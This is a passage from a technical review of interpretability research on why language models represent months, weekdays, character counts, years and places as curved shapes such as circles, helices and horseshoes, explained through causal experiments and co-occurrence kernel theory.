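The researchers first looked for the layer where Llama combines the two inputs. They found small subspaces in which they could swap one month for another and get the correct answer for the new month. The swap worked almost every time just before the MLP in layer 18, but the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points just after the MLP. The weekday and month circles were present at the word for the day or month. At the last token, where the addition takes place, the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the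 answer until layers 22 to 25.

Copying the activation for the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make Llama answer February, and in all three cyclic tasks the transfer worked at least 40% of the time. Copying in the other direction made an addition problem produce 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. Even when Llama got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so Llama often adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month.

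The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, perform the addition for numbers, hours, months and weekdays. They fall into groups that each work with one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Steering the answers through these waves required making the waves ten times larger than normal, so later layers may also use other information. Still, the experiments in both directions are strong evidence that Llama adds in decimal. Something other than addition by rotation must therefore explain the weekday and month circles, at least in this model.

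*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt about shapes that probes find during arithmetic. The researchers examined two-digit addition and multiplication in the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, always at the equals sign. They asked whether they could decode each quantity, what shape it formed, whether the shape belonged to that quantity and whether the answer depended on it.

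A shape found for one quantity may belong to a related quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit may be finding the encoding of 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it over a smooth cubic curve became stronger. This happened in 19% of 1,330 cases, each a combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the activations. Only 46 cases passed all four tests, partly because the criteria are strict and some quantities, such as the answer's last digit, were almost certain to fail.

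Shapes that belonged to a quantity affected the model's answers no more often than other shapes did (41% compared with 42%). Removing all the dimensions a probe used lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, while removing only those the shape occupied lowered it by 7.7. The shape occupied at most five dimensions and the probe typically used nine, so the smaller effect is unsurprising. Both interventions remove whole dimensions, including any straight component, so they don't test whether the bend matters.

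A ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (which combines two circles) usually fitted best. The only helix in the comparison had a single period, so this result doesn't refute the helix with four periods. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the radius may change because the model is already preparing its answer at the equals sign.

### Does the computation cause the bend?

If a curve forms because of a computation, it should appear when the model learns that computation. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break synthetic text at a fixed width. An ordered, one-dimensional encoding of the character count emerged during a sudden transition, as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training. As the encoding approached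 its final form, removing it increasingly worsened the model's predictions and made it predict fewer line breaks.

The transition resembled an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat in most directions but falls in at least one. The attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss surface briefly had a direction of negative curvature. This curvature is a property of the loss surface, not of the count's encoding. Starting with smaller weights delayed the transition.

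The timing suggests that the ordered encoding and the skill develop together, but it doesn't show which causes the other. It is also weak evidence about whether the encoding bends, since an ordered one-dimensional encoding can be straight, and removing the subspace would hurt the model whether the encoding is straight or curved. If all the text has the same width, the model doesn't need to compare the count with a varying width and could subtract the count from a constant instead. A strongly bent curve in such a model would therefore be evidence against comparison as the cause of the bending.

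Fine-tuning tests this more directly. When Todd and colleagues trained Llama on line breaks, its average error fell by about two-thirds, but the share of variance that an ideal helix explained rose only from 69% to 73%. Training directly on the helix raised this share to 93% but reduced the error less. A model can therefore get much better at breaking lines without its count curve moving much closer to a helix.

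The computation plays a larger role in the results for months. Training on the correct answers sharpened Llama's decimal circles and raised its accuracy to 71.9%, while training only on the circles raised it to 73.3%. The sharpened circles alone barely helped the original model, but copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. A task's demands can therefore strengthen existing circles, although most of the benefit seems to come through other changes.

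On balance, the evidence suggests that computation uses and refines curvature more than it creates it. The boundary heads rotate the count curve and arithmetic uses the decimal circles, but Llama has a weekday circle that does not help it add. To test whether comparison makes the count curve bend, researchers could train one small model on text with a single line width and another on text with many widths, keeping the distribution of character counts the same. If it does, the second model's curve should bend more. Comparison cannot be the only cause of such curves, because they also appear in word vectors trained without comparison or addition.

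## Text statistics: how similarity between nearby values sets the curvature

Methods such as word2vec learn word vectors only from which words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues derive the curves in these vectors from how often the words for different values appear together. With their theory, one can calculate how much a curve should bend, which depends on how quickly the similarity between two values falls as they move apart.

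### From shared contexts to waves

The theory starts with a table that has one entry for each pair of words. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, here within 16 words, and let P_i and P_j be their separate probabilities. The entry is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}.$$

Each entry in the co-occurrence table is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec approximately finds vectors whose inner products reproduce this table. If the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce it exactly, they are built from the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

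Karkada and colleagues then assume that the entry for two words that mark values of one quantity depends only on the distance between the values, a property they call translation symmetry. If so, "January" and "February" should appear together as often, relative to chance, as "October" and "November". The similarity kernel is the function that gives the entry for each distance, and the correlation length, σ, is the distance over which the kernel falls substantially.

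As we saw earlier, the principal components of such a table are sines and cosines, or Fourier modes. The kernel determines how much variance each mode gets. Here, researchers can measure the table in a body of text, so they can predict the shape of the curve from the text alone, before looking at any vectors.

### The variance of each wave

Calendar months form a loop, whereas years have two ends. For a quantity with two ends, Karkada and colleagues place the values between −1 and 1 and assume the kernel

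$$C(\Delta)=e^{-|\Delta|/\sigma}.$$

Two values a distance σ apart then have a similarity of 0.37. If there are enough dimensions and the values are closely spaced, a wave of frequency k has the variance

$$\lambda(k)=\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}.$$

Applying the kernel to a wave smooths it by replacing each point with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Subtracting σ² times the smoothed wave's second derivative from the smoothed wave, then dividing by 2σ, exactly undoes this. The second derivative of sin kx is −k² sin kx, so undoing the smoothing multiplies the wave by (1 + σ²k²)/2σ. The smoothing therefore multiplies it by the reciprocal, 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), which is the variance above.

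The ends of the range determine which frequencies can occur. For the sines, they must satisfy

$$\tan k=-\sigma k,$$

and the cosines satisfy a similar condition. The first component is a sine with k between π/2 and π, so it completes between half a wave and a whole wave over the range.

The curve's shape also depends on σ. In the formula, waves with k well below 1/σ all have a variance close to 2σ, while the variance of faster waves falls roughly as 1/k². If σ is small compared with the range, many waves have similar variances and the curve bends through many dimensions. If σ is large, even the first wave is in the range where variance falls as 1/k², so it has much more variance than the next.

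### How much variance the first component can hold

The first component's share is its variance divided by the total variance of all the components. Each vector has length 1, so the squared lengths add up to 2 over a range of length 2. Subtracting the part that belongs to the average vector leaves

$$2-2\sigma+\sigma^2\left(1-e^{-2/\sigma}\right).$$

If the range is ten times σ, then σ is 0.2. The condition for the sines gives k ≈ 2.654 and a variance of 0.312. The total variance is 1.64, so the first component accounts for 19% of it. If the range equals σ, then σ is 2, k is about 1.837, and the first component's share is 0.276/0.528, or 52%.

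The table compares these shares with those for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel with standard deviation σ. All the shares are calculations, not measurements from a model.

| Range divided by σ | First component, exponential kernel | First component, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 28% |
| 1 | 52% | 95% |
| Approaching 0 | 61% | 100% |

With an exponential kernel, the first component never holds more than 61% of the variance, however short the range. As the range approaches zero, the components' variances become proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, as in the earlier example of a curve that a linear probe decodes with an R² of 0.986. With a Gaussian kernel, the curve becomes almost straight as the range shrinks.

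The first component's share of the variance therefore depends on both the ratio of range to correlation length and the shape of the kernel near zero. Reducing the range from ten correlation lengths to one raises that share under either kernel. But at one correlation length, the other components still hold nearly half the variance under the exponential kernel, compared with only a twentieth under the Gaussian.

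Researchers have obtained the same results for data unrelated to language. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that the components of a long random walk in many dimensions have these same shares, including the 61% limit. The paper also examined a walk with a pull towards its centre. Once such a walk settles, the correlation between two of its positions decays exponentially with the time between them, so it has the kernel in the formula above.

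*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) covers the case in which the range equals σ. It analyzes how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 questions in 2005. In its model, each member has a position between 0 and 1 on a left–right scale, two members disagree on a share of votes equal to the distance between them, and similarity decays as e^(−distance). The first component would therefore hold 52% of the variance. The real votes produced two horseshoe-shaped curves, one for each party, even though the model describes each member with a single number.

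### A sharp peak and a rounded one

The two kernels differ so much over short ranges because the exponential kernel has a sharp peak at zero, while the Gaussian kernel has a rounded one. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2(1 − C). Near zero, this is about 2Δ/σ for the exponential kernel and Δ²/σ² for the Gaussian. The distance between neighbouring points is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the step Δ for the exponential kernel and to Δ itself for the Gaussian.

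Suppose the range equals σ and we divide it into 100 steps. With the exponential kernel, neighbouring points are 0.141 apart, and the path through them has a length of about 14. With 10,000 steps, the points are 0.014 apart and the length is about 141. The path length grows without limit as the steps get smaller. With the Gaussian kernel, the length is about 1 for both 100 and 10,000 steps.

The earlier argument that a short piece of a curve looks flatter than the whole is only partly true with the exponential kernel. Once the range is much shorter than σ, shortening it further doesn't make the curve any straighter.

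Modell and colleagues assume a rounded peak. Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the *squared* distance. From this they prove that every stretch of the quantity with length L corresponds to a piece of the curve with length

$$\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L.$$

For the Gaussian kernel, g(u) = exp(−u/2σ²), so the factor is 1/σ and a range of one σ gives a curve of length 1, as in the calculation above. For the exponential kernel, g(u) = exp(−√u/σ) has infinite slope at zero, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's hypothesis.

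A model with finitely many dimensions can keep only finitely many waves, and each wave is smooth. Truncating the exponential kernel therefore rounds off its peak, so similarity does fall with squared distance near zero. Similarity can also oscillate with distance, as we saw for curves squeezed into a few dimensions. Each additional fast wave adds about the same amount to the square of the curve's speed, so the curve's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of waves.

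Modell and colleagues found that distances along the curves usually matched a simple notion of distance only after they had reduced the activations to a few dimensions. Truncation may help explain this, since we would expect the same result if the dropped components contained many fast waves. Modell and colleagues suggest instead that the dropped components capture aspects of meaning that a simple distance leaves out. Their results don't distinguish the two explanations.

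We can't tell from words for months or years which kernel is right at very short distances, because different words are always at least one month or one year apart. With such discrete values, even the exponential kernel gives a path of finite length. In practice, the number of dimensions and the spacing of the words both limit how much this difference between kernels matters.

### Measuring the kernel in Wikipedia

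Karkada and colleagues measured the table in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. For months, an exponential kernel that wraps around the calendar fits the entries very well, except on the diagonal, where each word is paired with itself. They argue that this exception doesn't affect the order of the waves, because changing every diagonal entry by the same amount shifts all the variances equally. But that shift does change the components' shares of the total variance, including the first component's.

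Some of the entries for years were negative, so a constant was added before fitting the exponential. This doesn't affect the PCA result, because subtracting the average removes the constant. The symmetry is only approximate. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve for years has visible kinks at both.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked this symmetry for the months in a much smaller sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia. The average over all pairs the same number of months apart predicted the individual entries with an R² of 0.87, so the symmetry accounts for most of the variation in the table.

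The theory predicts the vectors from this kernel. Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the text and calculated the curve, then compared it with the principal components of word vectors trained on Wikipedia and of activations in Gemma 2 2B. The months form a loop in all three and the years form an open, rippled curve. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 points also formed a loop with the predicted waves.

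Impressively, a value of σ estimated from text predicts the shape of activations in a transformer. However, the comparison relies mostly on plots, and the theory doesn't generally predict the absolute size of the waves. The table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which the simplest version of the theory rules out. Karkada and colleagues relax this restriction in an appendix and report that the theory still predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes correctly.

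### US states on a curved sheet

Places on a map have two coordinates, so the theory predicts a curved sheet instead of a curve. On a regular grid, a cross-section of this sheet is shaped like a horseshoe. The largest components vary slowly across the map, for example from east to west, and smaller ones vary faster.

To test this, Karkada and colleagues compared the 48 contiguous US states in four ways: a theoretical table based only on the distances between the states' centres, word vectors, the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and Gemma 2 2B. The leading components show similar slowly varying patterns in all four. The researchers left out Gemma 2 2B's first component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

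This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months and years, because the theoretical kernel was chosen by eye instead of fitted to text. Its correlation length was 20 units, each roughly one degree of latitude. The centres of the states span about 19 units from south to north and 45 from west to east, so the sheet is about one correlation length tall and a little over two wide. The paper reports that the patterns hardly depend on the exact choice of kernel.

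### The month circle without the month pairs

The month vectors do more than copy the table entries for pairs of months, because they still form a circle in the correct order when those entries are erased. Karkada and colleagues set each of these entries to zero, as if the months appeared together only by chance, and computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The inner products of the new month vectors closely matched the original values of the erased entries.

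The information comes from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. To model this, Karkada and colleagues give each seasonal word a time of year at which it is most common. If two words vary independently around their own peaks, how often they appear together depends only on how far apart the peaks are. The whole seasonal vocabulary, including the twelve months, then has the symmetry that the theory requires.

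A large number of seasonal words makes the pattern robust, because the eigenvalues of its slow waves grow in proportion to the number of words, while erasing the month pairs always changes the same 144 entries. The vectors also have too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table, so they keep only the strongest patterns, which come from the whole vocabulary. With enough dimensions, they would also reproduce the zeros, and the circle would disappear.

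In a smaller version of the experiment, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order. The words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore the order, so the circle depends on having seasonal words in the table, not just more words. The experiment changed only the statistics behind word vectors, so it doesn't show what would happen to a transformer trained on altered text.

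*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* provides some separate support. It trained small networks to compress lists of which words occur in a piece of internet text. Correlations between the words led the networks to arrange their representations in clusters of related meaning and in cycles, especially when training penalised large weights. The usual account of superposition, in which features are uncorrelated and interference between them is only harmful, doesn't predict these arrangements.

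Storan and colleagues extended the theory from distances along a line or loop to other symmetries. For example, chord statistics in Bach's chorales barely change under transposition and inversion, so the theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. For stars, if the statistics depend only on the angle between them, the theory predicts waves on a sphere.

### Latitude and years should bend too

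This theory predicts curves for both latitude and years, so it doesn't explain why latitude would lie on a line and character counts on a curve. It is consistent with the high scores of linear probes, because the waves are easy to decode linearly. Part of the apparent contrast could therefore come from the methods, since researchers mostly studied latitude with probes and character counts with plots of averages.

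The theory allows some encodings to bend more than others. If σ were 20 degrees of latitude everywhere, the inhabited latitudes would span about six correlation lengths. With an exponential kernel over latitude alone, the first component would hold about 28% of the variance for the whole world and 52% for a region 20 degrees tall. World maps should then bend more than maps of the United States. But σ might well be larger for places on different continents, and we would need to measure it from text to find out.

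The symmetry can also hold on a different scale from the one we expect. Distances along GPT2-small's curve for years don't match differences in calendar years, but the correlation rose to 0.99 when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of how long before 2019 it was. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are about six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. For dates of the year, calendar distance already gave a correlation of 0.97. A theory based on distance therefore needs to explain which measure of distance the text follows, and the kinks at the world wars show that a single scale may not be enough.

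The vectors for integers also contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which the theory can't explain because smoothly falling similarity doesn't produce them. *Convergent Evolution* finds the same periods in how often each number occurs in the training text. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours, so the statistics depend on which numbers are involved as well as how far apart they are. Removing the contexts that numbers share with other words, or with other numbers, made their remainders harder to decode but left the waves in place. Frequency alone could therefore account for the waves, but not for how cleanly the vectors separate numbers by remainder.

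### What could replace co-occurrence for character counts

Character counts are the hardest case to explain with text statistics. No token in a wrapped document means "42 characters since the last line break", so there is no rate at which counts 42 and 43 appear together. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model computes the count from token lengths.

The mathematics still applies if the similarities come from another source, provided they depend on distance. The measured curves give some evidence about the kernel. With an exponential kernel, the first six components can hold at most 91% of the variance, but Haiku's hold 95%. The first two can hold at most 76%, but Haiku's hold 92% for the number of characters remaining. Haiku's curves are therefore too smooth for a full exponential kernel. They could come from a kernel with a rounded peak, or from an exponential kernel if the model keeps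 only the first dozen or so waves.

One candidate for the missing similarity is how alike the predictions are that two values lead to. This is easy to calculate for the number lists of Sarfati and colleagues, which came from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100 and means between 300 and 700. A standard measure of the overlap between two such distributions, the integral of the square root of their product, is

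$$e^{-\Delta^2/(8\cdot100^2)},$$

where Δ is the difference between the means. This is a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 200, so the means span two standard deviations and the first component would hold about 84% of the variance. The predicted curve is smooth and bends moderately. Sarfati and colleagues did observe a smooth curve, but they didn't test this kernel, and other measures of overlap would give somewhat different shares.

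For character counts, the table would have to compare what follows over the rest of the line, not just the next token. On a line 100 characters wide, a break is very unlikely after either 10 or 30 characters, so the count barely affects the next token in either case. But the two counts differ in how much more text will fit before the break. Researchers could estimate what follows each count from wrapped documents, without using a model.

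Errors in counting could also make neighbouring counts similar. Suppose the model's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five characters, and each estimated count has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The average activation for a true count of 42 then mixes the directions for 42 and nearby counts, so it overlaps with the average for 43. The similarity between averages follows a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of about seven characters. But on a line of 150 characters, this kernel would need about a dozen components to capture 95% of the variance, twice as many as in Haiku. Counting errors could therefore round off the kernel's peak, but something else would have to make it wide enough.

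The bends in Haiku's curve lengthen as the count grows, so neither candidate can match that curve if it depends only on the distance between counts. Rescaling the counts might restore the symmetry, as taking logarithms did for GPT2-small's representation of years, but the scale would have to come from the lengths of lines in the training text or from how errors accumulate as the model counts.
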